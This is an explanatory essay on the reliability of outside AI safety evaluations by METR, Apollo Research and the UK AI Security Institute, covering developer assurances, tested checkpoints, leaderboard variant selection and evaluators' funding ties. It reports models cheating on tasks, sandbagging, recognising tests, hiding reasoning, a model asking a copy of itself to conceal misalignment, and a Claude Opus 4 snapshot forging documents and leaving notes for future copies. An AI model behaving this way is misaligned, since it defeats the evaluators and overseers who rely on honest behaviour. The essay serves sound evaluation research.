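| OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work or let it handle security-critical functions without some human oversight | OpenAI | No direct check |
| The assumptions behind the 20-hour ceiling were reasonable | METR, with confidential information from OpenAI | METR had chosen the 60-day head start before it received the information |

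Small differences in the wording of a developer's assurance can matter. For GPT-5, OpenAI stated that no technique or internal tool was known to improve performance drastically. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it stated that it had shared any such technique with METR, which leaves open whether METR used it well. OpenAI trained this model in "compaction", which lets it keep working on a job that exceeds the amount of text it can handle at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) attributes a large improvement on a test of hacking websites to compaction. METR had tools for compaction and found no significant benefit in the time available, but OpenAI acknowledged that METR might not have made full use of them. The assurance could therefore be true even if METR had underestimated the model.

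### If an assurance were false

A false assurance from OpenAI would change what the model's performance on METR's tasks meant, though not the performance itself. If OpenAI had suppressed the model's abilities, the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would understate what the model could do, and METR's projection would have started too low. The projection multiplies its starting figure, so its result would be too low by the same proportion. If the true horizon were 4 hours, the worst case for April would rise from 13 hours 25 minutes to about 20 hours. That would not overturn METR's verdict, since METR considered even 20 hours too short to worry about, but it would leave almost no margin below that figure. METR did not say what horizon would be long enough to worry it.

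METR tested its estimate against errors of this size from other causes. Seven tasks had faults that may have made the model fail unfairly, and dropping them raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. The model had cheated in 14 runs, which METR had counted as failures. Counting them as successes gave about 3 hours 48 minutes, and making both changes gave 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning. But none of these recalculations could reveal a hidden ability, because they all reused runs in which the model might have been hiding it.

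To look for sandbagging, METR examined 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning, 30 entirely by hand. An automated monitor flagged seven of the others, and METR's staff judged all seven false alarms. In an earlier trial, the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. The transcripts are useful evidence only if the model's reasoning is candid. For that, METR relied partly on OpenAI's statement that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, so it was using one assurance to help check another. If that statement were false, METR might have seen clean transcripts whether or not the model was sandbagging, in which case they would be little evidence that it wasn't.

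METR had other reasons to doubt that the model was hiding much of its ability. The model failed all five attempts at each of two programming projects that would take a skilled person more than 20 hours, as GPT-5 had. It also seemed too unreliable for sophisticated deception, and a model hiding its ability would have had to underperform by about the right amount to land on the trend. METR acknowledged that its evidence on this point was weak. Some of the outside evidence supporting its conclusion, including benchmark scores showing a mild improvement over GPT-5, had also come from OpenAI.

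The remaining assurances support narrower conclusions. If OpenAI had given the model unsupervised access to security-critical systems, the time horizon and the forecast would still hold, but METR would have less reason to think that the model had not tampered with the evidence. If OpenAI knew of a result that contradicted METR's, the tests would still be genuine, but someone who had seen both results might reject METR's conclusion. If the confidential information about the 20-hour ceiling were misleading, it would weaken the six-month forecast more than the estimate for the present model. The forecast is the most vulnerable conclusion because it needs both an accurate measurement and accurate assumptions about OpenAI's future models.

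In its system card, OpenAI listed its own assurances among the grounds for METR's verdict, and added that it had confirmed that the results were in line with expectations and that METR was not missing key information. OpenAI was therefore open that the verdict depended partly on what it had told METR. But a reader who treated OpenAI's expectations and METR's verdict as separate evidence would count the expectations twice.

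### GPT-5.6 Sol

By June 2026 METR's measurements had become much less informative. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a newer version of its task collection, under a confidentiality agreement that also gave OpenAI the right to review the report. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task prohibited. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the model's measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts.

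| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The choice between failure and success changed the estimate by about an hour for the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but more than twentyfold for Sol. METR did not consider any of the three figures for Sol a robust measurement.

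METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It gave two reasons for thinking that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models: benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

METR has tracked that trend itself over many models, so this reason did not depend on OpenAI's word. But the trend cannot show whether Sol followed it, because the forecast is the same whether or not a model is about to break the pattern. The trend can set the starting odds, but evidence about Sol itself has to come from elsewhere. Without a reliable time horizon estimate of its own, METR took much of that evidence from OpenAI.

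OpenAI also used benchmark scores to reach its own verdict. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Sol looked for bugs in the company's past research experiments, trained small language models and entered machine-learning competitions. OpenAI concluded that Sol did not reach the "High" level for self-improvement, which is below Critical. METR did not name the scores it had received. If they were the scores OpenAI used, the two verdicts had a common source, and any error in it could have misled both organisations.

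Cheating could have affected OpenAI's scores too. In one of its tests, Sol had five hours to improve another AI model, and an automated judge gave a zero to any attempt it classed as cheating. METR's lowest figure, 11.3 hours, came from scoring cheating the same way. OpenAI's scores may still be a good guide to Sol's abilities, but a reader cannot assume they are free of the problem that spoiled METR's measurement.

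The finding that Sol cheats has better independent support, because the UK AI Security Institute, METR and OpenAI each saw misbehaviour in their own tests. The Institute's hacking tests found attempted cheating in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for the previous model, GPT-5.5. These results did not suggest that Sol was worse, whereas OpenAI's internal experiments did find more misaligned behaviour of some kinds. Differences between the tests may explain the disagreement, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often a model cheats.

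OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such overt misbehaviour, because a company able to do so would probably notice more dangerous tendencies as well. Although these reports came from OpenAI, they deserve more weight than a general promise of safety, since a company trying only to look good would have little reason to volunteer them. But they do not show how many incidents OpenAI missed. METR added that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection, and that no ordinary test before release could settle whether they had.

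Sol also provides a rough test of METR's November forecast. The usual counting method gave 11.3 hours in June, below the worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes that METR had projected for April. This is consistent with the forecast but only weakly confirms it, because the task collection is new and the uncertainty is very large.

### Can anyone catch a false assurance?

An evaluator that used only what it could verify would have to ignore much of what matters. METR could not have learned from tests alone whether OpenAI had trained a model on its own reasoning. A specific answer is also more useful than a general claim that the model is safe, because training records could later show that the answer was wrong, and OpenAI's staff would know which statement to correct. When OpenAI answered, it also knew that METR would be reading the model's reasoning and might notice something inconsistent with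 the answer.

A developer's assurance, like any other report, adds evidence if the developer would be less likely to give it when it is false. An assurance can fail this test even if the developer is not lying. Several of OpenAI's statements were about what it knew, such as that it had "no known evidence" against METR's results, which a company could honestly say without having looked. The public can also hold OpenAI only to summaries of its assurances. Lucas Sato of METR said that the published GPT-5 report left out the specific language of the checklist, but that the omissions did not affect METR's conclusions.

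An error on exactly this subject later came to light, although not in the models covered by METR's published assurances. Developers train models partly by using other AI models, called graders, to score their work. If a grader can see the model's private reasoning, or chain of thought, it may penalise the model for admitting to bad intentions, and the model may learn to stop admitting them. OpenAI was widely thought to avoid this. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety group Redwood Research criticised Anthropic for making the mistake and applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in preventing it. The praise rested partly on how openly OpenAI's models described their intention to misbehave and partly on what Redwood had heard about efforts inside the company.

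OpenAI then built a system to detect such training, ran it over past training runs and found that some graders had seen the reasoning of recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* names GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant as affected. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader had scored 1.5% of the training attempts. The finding shows that a company can make this mistake without noticing, so its staff could deny it in good faith. It does not show that OpenAI's assurances about GPT-5 or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were false, and nobody appears to have settled publicly whether they were true.

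OpenAI argued that the accident had probably done little harm. It said that seeing the reasoning had not measurably changed the graders' scores, and that a measure of how easily a monitor could detect misbehaviour from the reasoning had stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research mostly agreed, but estimated a perhaps 3% chance that the models had learned to leave power-seeking goals or other worrying thoughts out of their reasoning. It also pointed out that a model's reasoning can become less candid even if no grader sees it, because training on final answers can change the reasoning too, and a new model may pick up bad habits from an older model's output. An assurance that rules out only direct pressure on the reasoning does not cover these possibilities.

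Redwood's judgment of OpenAI's case depended on how it treated the facts OpenAI had not disclosed. If Redwood assumed that those facts supported OpenAI, the case looked very reasonable. If it counted only the evidence OpenAI had shared, the case was somewhat weaker. If it assumed that OpenAI had chosen what to disclose in order to persuade readers, the case was not convincing at all. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR came closest to the most trusting of these approaches, since it accepted OpenAI's assurances as true. A reader who does not share that trust can still accept METR's measurements but should put less confidence in its verdict.

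OpenAI answered questions about GPT-5.6 Sol by updating a questionnaire from the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which four developers had also supplied non-public information. METR has since proposed, in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, to analyse a developer's internal incidents and whether its training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. With enough access, METR could then investigate a question on which it had to take OpenAI's word in 2025.

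## Who chooses the model version that is tested

An evaluator can run its own tests, without relying on the developer's assurances, and still report on a model that nobody outside the company will use. During training, a developer saves many versions of a model, known as checkpoints or snapshots. The developer decides which version the evaluator gets, which safety measures are switched on, and how many days the evaluator has access. It may also keep training the model afterwards.

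### Independent evidence about another model

Readers want to know about the released model, and a finding about an early checkpoint applies to that model only as far as the two versions are alike. Such a finding is still not circular reporting, because the evaluator has not repeated what the developer said.

Suppose a fully independent evaluator, as accurate as the one in the earlier example, tests a checkpoint that has an 80% chance of matching the released model, meaning that both are safe or both are unsafe. If the released model is safe, the evaluator says "safe" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If the released model is unsafe, the evaluator says "safe" with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. The likelihood ratio is about 1.86, which raises the reader's confidence from 75% to 85%. An evaluator that echoed the developer a quarter of the time would have the same effect.

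An objection from an evaluator that sometimes echoes the developer lowers confidence to 30%, but an objection to the checkpoint lowers it only to 53%, because the fault may have been limited to that checkpoint. The developer can reply that it has since fixed the problem, and unless an outsider tests the final version, readers have only the developer's word that it did.

### Which way the error runs

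| How the test may differ from real use | Likely error |
|---|---|
| The evaluator gets an earlier checkpoint | Either way, since later training can remove a fault or add an ability |
| Safety filters are on | Understates what the model could do for someone who gets past them |
| Safety filters are off | Overstates what ordinary users can get from the product |
| The developer hides the model's reasoning | Usually understates danger, since a refusal or deliberate failure can look like inability |
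| The model has poor tools or little computing power | Understates ability |
| The evaluator has only a few days | Usually understates danger, though it also leaves no time to recheck alarming results |
| The company uses a stronger model internally | Leaves that model untested |

Computing power can have a large effect on results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking exercises in which the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit on how much text a model could process and produce from 10 million to 100 million tokens, or word fragments. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own hacking exercises when the surrounding software used compaction, although METR had found no significant benefit from the technique in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

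OpenAI now gives evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models. It also asks those who measure capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding tool. This should make underestimates less common, but it makes the evaluators' methods somewhat less independent of OpenAI's. If Codex limited a model's performance in some way, OpenAI and the evaluators could all miss the same ability.

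Tests before a public release can also come too late to cover a company's private use of a model. METR therefore allowed for a 60-day head start in its forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

### Three levels of access

Published evaluations often describe access too vaguely for readers to judge how strong the evidence from a clean result is. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below.

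| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | What the evaluator can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Query it and read its reasoning, including checkpoints and versions without safety training or filters | Outline facts about training data, statements about internal tests, and details of safety measures | Obvious dangers only |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Retrain it on the evaluator's own data and see the probabilities it gives to possible next words | Internal test methods and the settings used in deployment | With more confidence, dangerous abilities that ordinary questions miss but retraining brings out |
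| AL3, "white-box" | Inspect and alter its internal workings, and test its filters separately | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of training data | With the most confidence, hidden abilities, planted triggers and deliberate underperformance |

No access level allows an evaluator to rule out a danger completely. At AL1 the evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of possible questions, so it may miss a dangerous ability. At AL2 it can retrain the model, which can draw out behaviour that safety training has suppressed. At AL3 it can look inside the model for signs that the model is performing below its ability. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried this on a model whose weights were private.

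OpenAI assured METR that it knew of no contradictory results, which is the lowest grade of disclosure about internal tests. With full test reports, METR could have looked for contradictions itself.

Charnock and colleagues matched their access levels to three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access. The code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, but Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

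### Why developers limit access

Deeper access creates security risks. Someone who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out parts of its design, and a version without safeguards could help a criminal if it leaked or if an evaluator misused it. An evaluator that works with several companies might also unintentionally reveal one company's methods to another.

Outside evaluation also takes staff time, because engineers must build secure access and someone has to supervise the evaluators and answer their questions. Long evaluations can delay a release. They can also make the tested version less relevant, because a model may change considerably in the 20 business days before release. If the release date is fixed, a company can often give an evaluator more time only by handing over an earlier version.

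OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that by default the company gives evaluators models that are intended for public release or ready for production. It provides deeper access when a test requires it, and has supplied early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and, to some evaluators, the model's reasoning. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model with public weights, OpenAI retrained it to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the major AI companies could run that experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the experiment. The reviewers relied on OpenAI's data, and their comments led to changes in the final procedure.

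Charnock and colleagues thought that companies could probably manage most of these problems. For instance, an evaluator can work at the developer's offices or through a connection that leaves the model on the developer's servers. They thought the leading companies could reach AL2.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

In spring 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot deceived strategically more than any other leading model it had studied. In some runs the snapshot tried to write computer worms, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot, whether to the public or inside Anthropic.

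Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card that May, and added that its own staff had seen much the same behaviour. It attributed most of the problem to the snapshot being too willing to follow harmful instructions from whoever sets the model up, which it had not yet corrected. Most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Anthropic acknowledged that it had not run the same tests on the final model, but it believed that the final model behaved roughly like its other released models, based on similar scenarios in its own automated audit.

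On the day of release, readers had evidence from two organisations that the snapshot was deceptive, but only Anthropic's evidence that the final model was better. A commenter on the post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* thought it strange not to bring Apollo back for the final tests, but far worse that other companies did not admit such risks at all.

Apollo Research tested the released model for the same fault but did not publish the results until June. *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares the released model with the snapshot on seven tasks in two settings. When Apollo gave the models no goal, or a goal without urging them to pursue it, the released model schemed about half as often as the snapshot. When Apollo told them that nothing but the goal mattered, there was no significant change, with the released model scheming less on four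 tasks and more on three. Even the reduced rate was higher than that of any Anthropic Sonnet model.

These results support Anthropic's claim of improvement but fit its explanation less well. If the main fault had been too much obedience and Anthropic had fixed it, the largest gain should have come where the instructions were most forceful. Another possible explanation, based on Apollo's view of its own tests, is that better training makes little difference under forceful instructions, because Apollo designed them to override a model's inclinations and reveal what the model was able to do.

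Apollo also remained unsure whether its advice had been too cautious. It had not known how Anthropic trained the snapshot or what safeguards the company planned. Apollo later described the advice as a soft recommendation to investigate further and do more safety training first. Since then, at least with OpenAI, it has often tested versions closer to release. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists near-final checkpoints of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking, and a "representative final checkpoint" of GPT-5.5.

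### Llama 4 and the best of 27 variants

Apollo's snapshot made the released model look worse than it was. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick made the released version look better than it was on LMArena, a public leaderboard also called Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site enter a request and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and LMArena turns the votes into scores. The experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. By 12 April, the released version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), although the differences in score between models were often marginal.

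Meta had disclosed in fine print that the experimental version was "optimized for conversationality", according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). The voters were independent of Meta and there is no reason to doubt their votes, but the model they judged was different from the one Meta released. Because Meta had published the weights of the released version, LMArena could add it to the leaderboard within days.

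The experimental version was also one of many. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found 27 private Meta variants on LMArena's main leaderboard in the month before Llama 4 came out, and 43 when they included a separate leaderboard for images. They argued that a company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score will get an inflated result even if every variant is equally good. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on LMArena.

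The size of this effect follows from the mathematics of chance. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and random variation spreads their measured scores in a bell curve. Let Φ(*x*) be the probability that a single variant scores less than *x* standard deviations above the average. For the best of the 27 to fall below that level, all of them must, so

P(best score is below *x*) = Φ(*x*)²⁷

If scores are normally distributed, a single variant has about a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations above the true figure. With 27 variants, the chance that at least one does so is about 46%. On average, the best of the 27 scores 2.0 standard deviations above the true figure by luck alone.

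How many points a developer gains on LMArena by picking the best of several variants is disputed. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±21 points. If these were the usual 95% intervals, one standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 variants would gain about 21. The researchers' own simulation produced larger gains, but their paper is inconsistent about the size, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

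In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new visitors vote. It also points out that the identical copies' scores differed by no more than the expected noise. That is true, but a company that publishes only its best score benefits from this noise.

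LMArena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes the stronger argument that picking a better variant is different from picking one with a lucky score, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This defence works only if the developer releases the winning variant. Luck probably explains little of Maverick's fall from second place, since Meta had customised the experimental version to please people.

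If a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, LMArena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in after release. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every variant's score permanently and suggested a limit of about three private variants at a time.

The same problem could affect safety tests. If an evaluator tested several candidates for deception and the developer released the one with the best result, that result would probably be too favourable, and only a new test of the chosen version would correct it. Selection can also make a developer more cautious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 says that many of its dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest. A high score on those tests means more danger, so any luck in the selection makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

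### o3 and FrontierMath

A developer and an outsider can also report very different scores for what seems to be the same model on the same test. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, when most rival models scored around 2%. On 18 April 2025 Epoch AI, the research institute that created FrontierMath, reported a score closer to 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

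OpenAI had tested a version from before the release. According to Gülen (2025), its chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said that the higher score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which means that OpenAI let the model do far more computation on each problem. Epoch had also updated the problem set since December. Because the version, the computing power and the problems all differed, comparing the two scores does not reveal how much each mattered. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Epoch's test supported that figure but did not confirm the 25%.

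How each organisation ran the test probably mattered, because a similar gap appeared with the smaller o3-mini. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems with a programming tool, while Epoch, using its own software, got 11%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch acknowledging that it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods. The outsider's lower score looks like a useful correction to a company's boast when the test measures mathematical skill, but the same gap in a test of dangerous abilities would mean that the outsider had missed more than half of what the developer could get the model to do.

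OpenAI's funding raised a different concern. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and had access to them and their solutions, apart from 50 that Epoch held back. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems. Many people, including some who wrote problems, learned of the arrangement late.

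If OpenAI had broken its promise, access to the answers could have raised its score, but it would also have raised Epoch's score on any problem OpenAI had seen. The gap between the scores is therefore poor evidence of cheating, and a close match would not have ruled it out. The 50 problems that Epoch held back provide a better check because OpenAI had never seen them. Epoch AI now states beside its results that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

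### Models that recognise the test

Even an evaluator with the right version, enough time and good tools may see different behaviour from what users will see. A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, in which case the results will understate the danger.

Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, less than two weeks before the release. It found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little without designing new experiments, which would take a long time, and declined to give a formal assessment. In a statement that Anthropic printed in the system card, Apollo wrote that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. A reader who saw only that Apollo had tested the model and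 found nothing egregious might have taken this as evidence that the model was aligned.

The UK AI Security Institute spent three working days testing an early snapshot of the same model and found no sabotage of AI safety research. It also measured how well the model recognised tests and compared it with two earlier Claude models.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
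| Recognised a single conversation as a test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picked the test out of two conversations when asked | 62% | 72% | 80% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often in the Institute's scenarios but was much better at recognising them, so an evaluator who only searched the model's words for signs of suspicion would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The Institute warned that this awareness complicated its finding of no sabotage. It later confirmed that its findings appeared to hold for the final model, a check that was missing when Anthropic released Opus 4.

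Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and gave OpenAI the result along with a measure of the model's awareness that it was being tested. Apollo led the model to think that high scores might cause OpenAI to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. The model still answered almost everything correctly, which suggests that it was not sandbagging. But its reasoning showed at least moderate awareness of an alignment test in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples, so it may have answered honestly because it recognized the test. In May 2026, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test awareness Apollo had observed.

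Evaluators can make their scenarios more believable. Apollo Research had to correct implausible dates, and model files too small to contain a model, because the models it tested were checking them. Developers can also alter the model itself. Anthropic tried suppressing Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested, then repeated several of its tests. Suppressing these representations requires white-box access, so an outside evaluator without it must rely on the developer's account of how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

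## Payment, future access and personal ties

Even with the right version of a model and enough time to test it, an outside evaluator still has to judge which tests to run, how to score doubtful results, when to stop looking for problems and how firmly to word its conclusion. METR published all three of its very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, but an evaluator that wanted to please the developer could have published only the one that suited the developer best. An evaluator could also favor the developer without noticing, by giving the benefit of the doubt to people it likes or depends on.

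An evaluator's leaning towards or against the developer changes how informative its verdict is, even if the evaluator has its own data. Suppose again that the developer has called its model safe and a reader is 75% confident that it is. A neutral evaluator passes 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones. An evaluator that leans towards the developer might pass 95% and 60%, and one that leans against the developer might pass 70% and 10%.

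| Evaluator | Reader's confidence that the model is safe if the evaluator agrees | Reader's confidence if it objects | Unsafe models it flags, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards the developer | 83% | 27% | 40 |
| Neutral | 90% | 30% | 70 |
| Leans against the developer | 95% | 50% | 90 |

A verdict is more convincing when it goes against the evaluator's leaning. But readers can judge this only if they know which way the evaluator leans, so they need to know who pays it, what else it wants from the developer, and who its staff know.

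### Who pays

METR takes no fee and is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it also refuses donations made by employees of the leading AI developers or at their direction. The developers, which charge their customers by the token, do give METR access to their models and what it calls "significant free tokens".

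Apollo Research takes the opposite view of fees. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should earn a fair wage, as they do in more established industries, and says that Apollo generally asks for the market value of its work. Apollo will not accept pay that depends on the result, or grants or investment from a company it evaluates or expects to evaluate. In January 2026 it announced that it was leaving the charity that had housed it and becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter.

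FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation that also advises developers, charges them market rates where it can, arguing that free work would subsidise private companies. By that reasoning, METR's donors are subsidising Anthropic and OpenAI. To protect its independence, FAR.AI caps revenue from for-profit developers at 10% of its total, according to its *We are committed to transparency*. This limits the financial damage a developer could do by no longer hiring it. FAR.AI also promises to disclose the share of its revenue that comes from these developers.

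The terms of a fee may matter less when the evaluator has other business with the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and sets the condition that an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership to bring Claude models to businesses and train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use them. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial reason to want Claude to be trusted. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of twelve evaluation organisations, would rule out an evaluator that has other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture would seem to fail that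 test while the partnership lasts.

Investors can create a similar tie. Irregular, a private firm that tests models' hacking ability for OpenAI and other developers, announced in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million in a round led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Sequoia had already invested in OpenAI. An investor in both companies has little to gain from a damaging report by Irregular about OpenAI, although nobody has shown that Sequoia influenced any of Irregular's findings.

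### Free tokens and the next invitation

SE Gyges (2026) answers *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no, partly because METR refuses cash from developers but accepts their main product, tokens. Gyges is sure that METR would never resell them, but estimates that it could make many millions of dollars by doing so.

How far free tokens compromise an evaluator depends on what it uses them for. When METR runs Claude on its test tasks, the tokens only give it access to the model it is evaluating, and paying for them would mean that the evaluator paid the company it was inspecting. But METR also uses free tokens from developers for research and engineering, and it would otherwise have to buy those tokens with donations. For its assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, METR took no payment and used its free tokens mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR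 Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That use falls between the other two, since METR was analysing evidence about Anthropic but could have used another company's model to do it.

Access is probably worth more to METR than the tokens. METR's website labels each evaluation report by whether the developer took part. Of 15 reports from March 2023 to September 2026, METR produced 12 in partnership with developers, including every report on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. It produced the other three without any company's involvement, all on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights are public. METR could keep testing models like these without anyone's permission, but it could not test an unreleased Claude or GPT model without the developer's cooperation.

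An evaluator that takes no fee still has something to lose, because it needs the developer to grant access again for every new model. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an older statement in which METR described its early evaluations as informal pilots and acknowledged that it had no formal commitments from companies to provide access. Gyges argues that METR's staff will know that Anthropic can remove them if they "don't play nice". That knowledge can affect them even if Anthropic never makes a threat.

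A developer also has something to lose by ending an evaluator's access, especially if it has publicly announced the arrangement. Apollo Research advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic still gave Apollo access to Claude Opus 4.6, so at least one severe verdict did not end a relationship. This is weak evidence about the general case, because if an evaluator softened its findings to keep its access, there would be no severe verdict on record.

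Long collaborations can also give evaluators a stake in the developer's methods. In November 2026 Apollo Research announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own training or oversight. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents this as a continuation of joint research in which the two organisations stress-tested OpenAI's anti-scheming training. Apollo knows that training better than almost any other outsider. But if the training had a flaw that the joint research missed, Apollo would have to report that both it and OpenAI had overlooked it.

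### Donors who also invest in AI companies

In two blog posts in late 2026, the social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman argued that such ties are found throughout the field. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the links between AI companies, charities and members of the AI Evaluator Forum. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up organisations that call themselves independent evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. Many of the charities are part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good and has long treated AI as a threat to human survival. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded their inspectors.

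Gyges traces one of these chains in detail. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of non-profit work on AI, and its main backers have invested in Anthropic. It funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. METR later received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but concedes there is no proof.

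METR's published list of donors includes Schmidt Sciences, founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn. According to Anthropic's 2021 announcement of its first large funding round, Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz, co-founder of Coefficient Giving. METR can therefore truthfully say that it takes no money from AI companies, even though some of its money comes from people who invested in one.

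It is less clear which way this would push METR. Someone who pays a fee wants a good result, whereas these donors fund METR because they fear what AI might do, and some of them may welcome bad news. They may also have given up any personal gain. Bak-Coleman anticipates the reply that some of the billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and says he objects to the structure, not to anyone's intentions. But a structure biases a finding only if someone in it has both a reason to want a different result and a means of getting it. Donors could have the means, since they can decline to renew a grant, but a reason is harder to establish for them than it would be for an oil company.

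Common funding may do more to make evaluators resemble one another. If the same few donors decide which organisations survive, those organisations may share assumptions about which dangers matter and how to test for them. Bak-Coleman points out that Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was a founding adviser to Transluce, a non-profit that also tests AI models. OpenAI has engaged both METR and Transluce to assess it from inside the company. Because of these ties, their agreement may not be two independent opinions, though this is not evidence that either favours OpenAI.

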